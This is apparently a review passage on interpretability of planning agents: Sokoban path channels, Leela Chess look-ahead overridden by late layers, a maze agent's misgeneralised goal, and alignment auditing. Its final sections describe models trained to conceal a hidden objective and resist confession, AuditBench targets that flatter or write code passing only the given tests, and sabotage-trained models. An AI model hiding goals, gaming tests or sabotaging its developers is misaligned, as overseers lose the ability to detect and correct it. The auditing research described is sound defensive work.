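The results for random directions varied greatly from one set to another, so their averages are rough, but the difference is still large, especially in the third layer. The edit marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent found the rest.

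On ordinary hard levels, which are a tougher test, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a single move and needed a more precise edit to get an effect. Their probe for box movements redirected the agent as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rises to 82.5% if a success means that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock. For the agent's own movements, the corresponding figures are 7.1% and 20.7%. When the editing stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan. That could be a sign that it evaluates plans, but the researchers suggest that some of the failures occurred because they had edited only one square, and the activations at other squares still contained the old route.

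They also looked for signs that the network compares the values of competing plans, and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense. A year later, mostly the same team examined the weights and revised that conclusion.

### Channels that store paths

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues manually inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and could label most of them.

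| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will go in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the positions of targets |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

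The first three groups are the *path channels*, 59 in all. If a "box right" channel is strongly active along four neighbouring squares in a row, the network plans to push a box right across them. The probes in the earlier studies combined information from these channels.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box must go right from a square now and another must go down from it later. The long-term "down" channel is already active, but the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel off. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears, and the "down" activation moves into the short-term channel.

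### Extending a path from both ends

The first layers of the network start short pieces of path next to boxes, targets and the agent. Kernels then extend them. For a "box right" channel in a single corridor, leaving out the nonlinear functions and the other channels, the update looks roughly like this:

$$R_{\text{new}}(x)=R(x)+f\,R(x-1)+b\,R(x+1)-S(x)$$

$R(x)$ is the activation at column $x$, and $f$ and $b$ are positive weights. The term with $f$ extends a path forward, since a push to the right from column 3 brings the box to column 4, where the next push begins. The term with $b$ extends it backward. $S(x)$ is a stop signal at walls and targets.

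If a box is at column 2 and its target is at column 7, the agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network begins with activations at column 2, where the box is, and column 6, next to the target. One update adds 3 and 5, and the next adds 4, which completes the path. Extending the path only forward from the box would take four updates. The real network can extend a path several times per move because it repeats the process in three layers and over three ticks.

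Other kernels make turns, for example by passing activation from "right" to "down". Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels that go straight, so a path tends to continue in a line until something stops it. Taufeeque and colleagues call all these kernels a transition model because they encode how a push changes a box's position.

### Abandoning a dead end

The same kernels can also erase a path. In the equation, if an obstacle makes $R(6)$ strongly negative, the term $b\,R(6)$ lowers the activation at column 5. If the activation at column 5 also becomes negative, it lowers the activation at column 4, and so on back along the path.

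In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing backward from the target reached a fork where it could go straight on or turn. The straight branch had the stronger activation but led round a bend and into a wall. Negative activations then spread from the wall back to the fork and weakened that branch. The other branch took over and joined the path growing from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the blocked branch and planned a route straight through the wall.

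The researchers repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned step lost more than half its activation after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activations in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

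### One box, two equally good routes

If a box is above and to the left of a target, with open floor between them, the agent can push it down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally long.

1. By the second tick, parts of both routes have appeared. At the box's own square, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active.
2. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend both routes in straight lines and then around the corner, until stop signals end the growth at the target.
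3. Meanwhile, the two directions inhibit each other at the box's square. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right", and by the sixth tick it has won.
4. With "right" suppressed at the first square, the route that begins with it fades, and only down-then-right remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this competition *winner-takes-all*. Made-up numbers show how a tiny difference in the weights can settle a perfect tie. Let $D$ and $R$ be the activations for "down" and "right" at the box's square, both starting at 1, with negative results set to zero:

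$$D_{\text{new}}=1.5D-0.5R,\qquad R_{\text{new}}=1.4R-0.5D$$

After one update, $D$ is 1.00 and $R$ is 0.90. After four, they are 1.52 and 0.16, and after five, $R$ is zero. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions in the real network, both routes stayed active. Only short-term channels compete, so the competition doesn't erase plans for later.

The network then turns the winning path into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel, shifted up by one square. Agent channels also extend paths that take the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the part of the path at the agent's current position, and the final block of the network reads the move from them.

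### How well the account holds up

If the path channels store the plan, erasing what they have accumulated should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored activations of a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the board but lost anything built up over earlier moves. This cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. Because the larger drop might only reflect the larger number of channels, the researchers also disrupted random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more, though the others also store something useful.

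Editing individual channels according to their labels also redirected the agent. Edits to box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe on the same generous measure, which counts any alternative direction as a success. The margins of error are about two points on each side, so this is a small improvement at best. The gain was much clearer for agent-movement channels, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

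The account also helped researchers repair a failure. Replacing the network's final block with a small probe lets it play on larger boards, but it fails on zigzag mazes bigger than 15 by 15. The path activations fade as they travel, because training only required them to cross a small board. Multiplying the kernels that maintain them by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The researchers tried several ways of strengthening the weights before choosing this one, and a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on one large level. Even so, the repair is better evidence for the account than a match with the network's existing behavior would be.

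Random seeds can change the circuit a network learns, as He and colleagues found in language models, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more training runs. An automatic search found short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels in all of them. Most also had the mutual inhibition pattern. The search is imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against the hand-made labels for box and agent channels in the original network.

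### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one channels have no label. The team is confident that these affect actions only through the short-term path channels, but they sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels. The labelled channels don't fit their descriptions perfectly. When the team predicted the activations of box-movement channels from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the true activations. The tidy extension kernels are averages over many channels, and most of the individual kernels checked for one direction don't show the ideal pattern.

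The account also leaves some behaviour unexplained. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, and nobody knows how the network steers them. The agent sometimes leaves one box to work on another and then returns to the first, to save walking. Moving its starting position by one square can change which plan it chooses, with no apparent benefit.

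### From "value function" to "path channels"

The paper's first title continued "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban". An RNN, or recurrent neural network, carries its activations forward from one step to the next. A value function estimates how good a position or course of action is. In the 2025 paper, the team argued that path activations serve as a value function because they carry evidence for or against a route along its length, and the route with the strongest activations is selected. The team also presented the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned searcher with its own objective, as they had in a 2024 post, *Pacing outside the box*.

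Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) make more careful claims in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR. The new title names the parts they found. The abstract describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the algorithm as "planning-like", and doesn't mention a value function. The change was partly in tone, since the conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer and list "sort of a value function" among the findings.

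The cautious wording fits the evidence better. One experiment in the 2025 paper started the network with two partial routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because the activation along it was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. Path activations therefore don't measure length, although the training reward penalises every step. The agent normally takes short routes because they connect first, so no part of the network has to represent a preference for them. The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an "explicitly represented" objective, and whether such a network has one depends on how strictly one reads those words.

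### Judged by the three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The evidence that this agent forms plans is very strong. Two teams could read its future moves from separately trained networks, and one of them traced how the weights assemble these moves into paths. Edits to whole routes in simple levels and to single moves in ordinary levels have also established that the plans influence its actions.

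Evaluation is harder to establish. The kernels predict where a push will take a box, and experiments with altered activations show that the network drops a path because the path runs into a wall. That meets the condition in a limited form. But a good Sokoban player must also foresee that one box will block another or cut off the agent. Bush's agent seemed to do this in the corridor, but the circuit described by Taufeeque and colleagues handles each box separately, so it doesn't account for this ability. The network also takes the first good connection it finds instead of comparing complete plans as a chess program would. Someone who uses the word "search" only for such comparisons could reasonably accept that the agent plans without calling the process search.

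A list of memorised turns is no longer a plausible explanation for how the network plays. Such a list wouldn't produce partial routes that grow from both ends, retreat from walls and improve with time, and it wouldn't work on larger boards after a change in the strength of a few kernels.

### Why this network was unusually easy to read

Much of this success depended on the network's layout. Every channel has the shape of the board, so researchers could view its activations as a picture after correcting for shifts of a square or two. Each kernel applies to every square, so they only had to explain it once. Many individual channels had a recognisable meaning, and the team didn't need a sparse autoencoder to separate them. The plan consists of moves on a visible grid, so anyone can check it against the agent's actual moves.

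Other designs may learn other methods. Both teams found signs of plans in a ResNet, a network that also processes the board as a grid but has no memory between moves. Nobody has yet traced its weights in comparable detail. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that similar work could find and correct the goals of language-model agents, if those agents search internally. However, a plan to edit a set of files has no board to map onto, so an investigator would first have to discover how the model represents it.

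## A worked case: look-ahead in a chess network, and its override

Leela Chess Zero's policy network keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, so its internal representations can be mapped onto the board. Like the Sokoban player, it represents moves it has yet to make, and interfering with those representations changes the move it plays. In thousands of chess puzzles, however, it selects the winning move partway through its layers and then plays a different one.

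### Choosing the puzzles

When Leela plays as a full engine, the search program uses the network's policy output to choose which moves to explore, and a separate value output to estimate who will win. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy without the search, so any look-ahead they found had to happen inside the network. The policy plays well even without search. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela policy network by itself has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far beyond most amateurs.

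A network might play this well by recognising familiar patterns, so the researchers looked for positions where patterns were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count a move by either side as one move, so the third move in a line is the player's second. They discarded puzzles that a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, could solve. They kept only puzzles where the opponent's reply was nearly forced, so that there was one definite future move to look for, and where Leela assigned a probability of at least 50% to each of the player's moves. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

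In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The first move's target square is g6, and the third move's is h4.

To get contrasting positions for activation patching, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network. Such a change spoils the winning move for a reason that the weaker network fails to detect, so patching should identify whatever allows Leela to detect it.

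### Three lines of evidence

The researchers copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a fall of 1.88 leaves it with

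$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}}\approx 0.13$$

or 13%. The altered square and the first move's target square also matter, as one would expect from the network's design. Among the other 61 squares, the researchers took whichever had the largest effect in each puzzle. These maxima averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%.

Information about h4 has to reach g6 to affect the knight move's score. One attention head, L12H12, often carries it there. Setting the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

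Leela also has heads that connect squares a bishop's or rook's move apart, like the ones for knight moves. In the example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of h4, which should hide what a rook there would attack. They tried this only in puzzles with lines longer than three moves, and in 60% of them the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence in the study that the network works out the consequences of a future move as well as representing it.

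Finally, a probe that was given the first move's target square identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner said in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the probe alone would have left him worried about any claim of mechanism. Subtracting the probe's direction often damaged the network's play, but so did other changes to the activations. His team had no edit that made Leela switch to a different line of moves, whereas edits to the Sokoban player's plan made that player take another route.

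### What the selection leaves out

Jenner and colleagues sensibly kept only the puzzles Leela solved, because when it misses the winning move, nobody knows which line, if any, it was evaluating. But their results describe how the network succeeds in unusually difficult positions, and Jenner's impression was that the same mechanisms are much rarer in random positions.

The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original collection. Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing L12H12's one special weight had less effect than zeroing all its others. Some puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but that simpler rules often determine the move.

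### Looking further, and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect for the seventh was small, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The network's look-ahead seems to be limited to about seven moves.

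The mechanism also depends on the position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, especially if the line ends in checkmate. A neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in lines without a checkmate. L12H12 generally responds to the same pattern of captures whether it comes at the start of the line or two moves later, although Cruz found exceptions.

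Cruz also looked for signs that the network looks ahead along more than one line. From about 4 million puzzles, he selected some 600 in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The effects were small, and they don't necessarily show that the network compares the lines internally. Because the probabilities add up to one, anything that lowers one move's score also raises the other's probability. But the result does suggest that each first move's score depends on its own follow-up.

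Jenner described an informal check on a few positions with two routes to checkmate. Interfering with one route left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both lowered it. More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down Leela's attention and MLP layers into sparse features and reported that it reasons about moves in parallel. These results make it fairly likely that Leela follows several lines at once, though not that it searches through them as a chess program does.

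### Search, look-ahead or patterns?

Jenner reserves the word "search" for comparing several lines of play. In principle, a network could look ahead without search by following one promising line and, if that line fails, falling back on a safe move chosen by rule of thumb.

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' forum post announcing their results doubted that the results showed even look-ahead. Leela might have learned the knight sacrifice on g6 as a pattern with a long list of conditions: the black king is on h8, White controls g8, a rook can reach the h-file, no black knight guards h4, and no black bishop can drop back to h6 to block the check. A network that checks such a list also needs information about h4, so patching that square would damage its play as much as it would if the network looked ahead.

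The two kinds of network should differ in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had shown a piece blocking this checkmate, a pattern-matching network would miss the block, while one that played through the moves would detect it. The commenter proposed training a network to predict both good moves and forced checkmates, but leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still predict checkmates that use that tactic, by following the moves it has learned to choose and assessing the final position.

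Jenner replied that the difference is one of degree. A rule about a bishop blocking a rook's checkmate on h4 might extend to the whole h-file, then to all checkmates by rooks, then to those by bishops, and so on towards a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that do the same job in many kinds of position. He expected a network to pass the proposed test for a narrow tactic but was less sure about a broad one. The commenter answered that the objection holds even without a sharp boundary, as long as some networks that clearly just match patterns would produce the same experimental results.

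The commenter is right about the patching and the probe. The heads are harder to explain by a separate pattern for every tactic, but a network could also build its patterns from reusable parts. Cruz concedes that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. To settle the question, someone would probably have to work out Leela's algorithm from its weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for much of the Sokoban player's.

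### Solutions that appear and disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that Jenner's filter had excluded. They used the logit lens to read off the move the network would choose at each layer. Leela rescales its residual stream after every addition, so they set the additions of later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. The resulting moves were sensible. In a tournament between the layers, the policy read from the input alone was rated 351, the middle layers about 1,000 to 1,100, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

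They call a puzzle *forgotten* if the network ranks the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Their other filters were much like those of Jenner and colleagues, and they also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

One forgotten puzzle is a checkmate in two that begins with a queen capture on f1. The table shows the capture's probability at each of the last layers, with layers numbered from 0 to 14. The last column gives the network's estimate of the player's winning chances after each move.

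| Move | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Chance of winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% | 99.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 37% | 0.3% |

The retreat became the network's first choice. The winning chances come from running the network again on the position after each move, so they weren't available when it chose. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network rated the position after the right move above the position after its own choice.

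### The look-ahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier tests on these puzzles and got similar results, which suggests that the network still looks ahead in them. The third move's target square again stood out in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the checkmate example, it cut the winning move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

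It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the solutions the network later dropped. Sandmann and colleagues' patching test detected look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could use. They then took 2,068 of these in which the right move was still the favourite at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they zeroed the head's strongest other weight. Zeroing the matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures because the information can also travel by other paths, but the network may have used simpler patterns to find the right move in many of the remaining puzzles.

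### A preference for safe moves

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must be displacing it. The solution usually involves a sacrifice (87.3% of cases), and the network usually plays a quiet move instead (68.3%).

This suggested that the late layers favour safe play. To check, Sandmann and colleagues used an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, whose human-written formulas score features such as the safety of each king. They calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change these scores. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

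They then steered against this preference. They used 10,000 ordinary positions to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting, chosen without using the forgotten puzzles, recovered 71.7% of them. Random directions had a far smaller effect on the general set.

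This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the override, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates how much it explains. The researchers subtracted a vector half as long as the average activation vector, which is a big change. With that vector subtracted, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the subtraction does more than uncover answers the network already had.

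Another worry is that the steering simply makes the network favour captures, checks and sacrifices. The solutions to 98.3% of forgotten puzzles begin with one of these moves, so any push towards them would recover some of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues compared 31 of Stockfish's features and found that those more closely tied to these types of move tended to steer better. But three of their four safety-related features, including the opponent's threats, steered better than expected from this trend.

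They haven't traced how the final layers implement the preference. They also ran their causal tests on only one network, although forgotten puzzles appear in every other Leela network they checked. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) fine-tunes a newer, larger network and notes that the interpretability results it draws on come from the smaller one.

### Present, active and overruled

Training did not reward these mistakes. Leela's policy learns to imitate how often the search program visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Positions like these probably never came up in training, where caution usually worked. The final layer also helps much more often than it hurts. Without it, the network finds the first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it normally solves.

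Even if an investigator finds a routine and shows that it affects the output, the agent may not act on the routine's result. In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead supports the right move, but another part of the network outweighs it. A wrong move also doesn't show that the routine is missing. An investigator who tested only the network's final choices might have concluded that it couldn't find a checkmate in two.

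Testing only puzzles the network solves hides this problem, because in those cases its choice always matches the right line. Such a sample can show that look-ahead contributes to good moves, but not how often something else overrides it. To estimate that, an investigator has to choose situations without regard to what the agent does in them, run the same internal tests on its failures, and trace the routine's result through to the output.

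When Leela plays as a full engine, its search program corrects most of these errors by trying the neglected move and evaluating the position that follows. With a limit of 8 positions, it finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with a limit of 2,048, it does so in 99.1%. An agent that acts directly on its network's output has no search to correct such errors.

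## Finding out what an agent is pursuing

An agent can plan well and still pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. The 2021 study that reported it also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and other researchers later examined the internals of one of those agents to find out what it was heading for.

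### Cheese or corner

The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small colour image of the maze as input. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, in which the cheese always lay within the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. When experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes walked past the turning that led to it and carried on towards the top-right corner.

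In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for what influences whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. The routes to the cheese and the corner often overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In 5,239 runs through mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training block, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

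Three distances helped predict which way the agent would go: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A simple statistical model using them predicted the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of new mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the distances remove a little over a third of the errors. Straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which is odd because the agent has to walk around walls. They suggest that cheese that looks close activates the agent's pursuit of it. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen other networks, each trained with the cheese in a block of a different size.

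### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels whose positive activations track the cheese's position.

To test what the channels do, the researchers replaced the activations in all 11 channels with activations from a different maze. The agent's most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they carry a little other information as well.

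The researchers then tried to make the agent go where they wanted. They set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to a large positive value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the spot was from the agent's usual route to the top right.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step of the direct path to the chosen square. Over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

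The researchers also steered the agent by adding or subtracting whole patterns of activations. The first pattern was the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The second pattern was the difference between a maze and a version whose open squares reached further up at the top right. Adding it drew the agent towards that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

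### Why "its goal is the corner" claims too much

Reaching the corner is at most one of this agent's goals, even though the agent sometimes walks past the cheese. When cheese and corner conflict, it goes for the cheese in most mazes. In some mazes it reaches neither, and in one example it stopped well short of the corner until the researchers added the corner pattern.

The internal evidence is also weaker for the corner than for the cheese. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese but no comparable channels for the corner, and the corner pattern works in only one direction. A general tendency to move up and to the right would also have served the agent well in training. One could test for this tendency with a maze where a dead end leads up and right and the real route to the corner starts by going down. An agent with only the tendency should enter the dead end, while one that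 seeks the corner should take the detour.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. That fits the data better than a single goal, but the word "goals" may still overstate what the network has. A constant pull towards the top right, plus an attraction to cheese that looks close, would produce much the same choices even if nothing in the network selected between goals. The experiments do establish that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves.

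### Planting an objective in a language model

A language model could be pursuing almost anything, whereas an agent in a maze has only a few likely goals. An investigator also can't test a language model's goal by moving an object, as with the cheese in the maze. Researchers have therefore set up auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a particular objective and hide it, and a second group, who don't know the objective, tries to find it.

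Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human raters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained to have this objective. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on documents about an invented research paper from Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

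Holding back a few preferences can show whether a model has learned an objective or only a list of habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B with simpler training and held back five preferences. The replica catered to those five as well. It could do so only by using the information about reward models in its training documents, so "objective" is a fair word. An automated interrogator could get earlier versions of the replica to talk about reward-model biases, but after training against such confessions, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it already knew the objective.

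### The dictionary or the data?

Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the objective. One way to find it was to use a sparse autoencoder, whose features suggested a connection to reward models. But that autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to its successes. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, the agent could win with an autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been a roundabout way of searching for incriminating text. If so, the agent's success depended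 largely on the training data containing such text, and an auditor couldn't count on that for a goal that no document describes.

The replication is a partial counterexample. Its researchers used an off-the-shelf autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active on the documents and also where the replica catered to the supposed preferences, for instance by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and only partly to machine learning. The researchers also knew the secret when they picked the feature out of the 20 most active ones, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the secret.

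The auditing agent won the game in 13% of single runs, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. When Bricken and colleagues pooled findings from many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. They had developed the agent on the same game, so both rates may be lower on a new game.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a tool on one planted objective gives only limited evidence of how well it works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

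The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows selected results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
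| The target writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| The target continues a reply whose opening words the auditor supplies, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the target's activations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. Tools that use activations did best on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they made the auditor slightly worse on average.

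Some successes don't show in the averages. On one of the models, the auditor discovered the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs without extra tools. With a sparse autoencoder it did so in eight, because features about government and regulation prompted the auditor to ask about those subjects. But two of the tools that use only the model's text did better on the same model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs. *Activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14.

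Sometimes the tool found the right evidence and the auditor didn't understand it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and think it may narrow as agents improve. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is well behind today's best models, which partly explains the low scores.

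Behaviour alone can be enough to identify a model's goal when the model doesn't hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones.

### Turning activations into text

Autoencoder features come as long lists that someone has to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced a method that produces sentences instead, the *natural language autoencoder*. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average squared error

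$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\bar h\|_2^2\right]}$$

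Here $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error were 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

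An auditor may not have to train a new pair for every model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a pair trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model, explaining almost as much of the variance.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game. They trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no access to the target's training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it won 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools.

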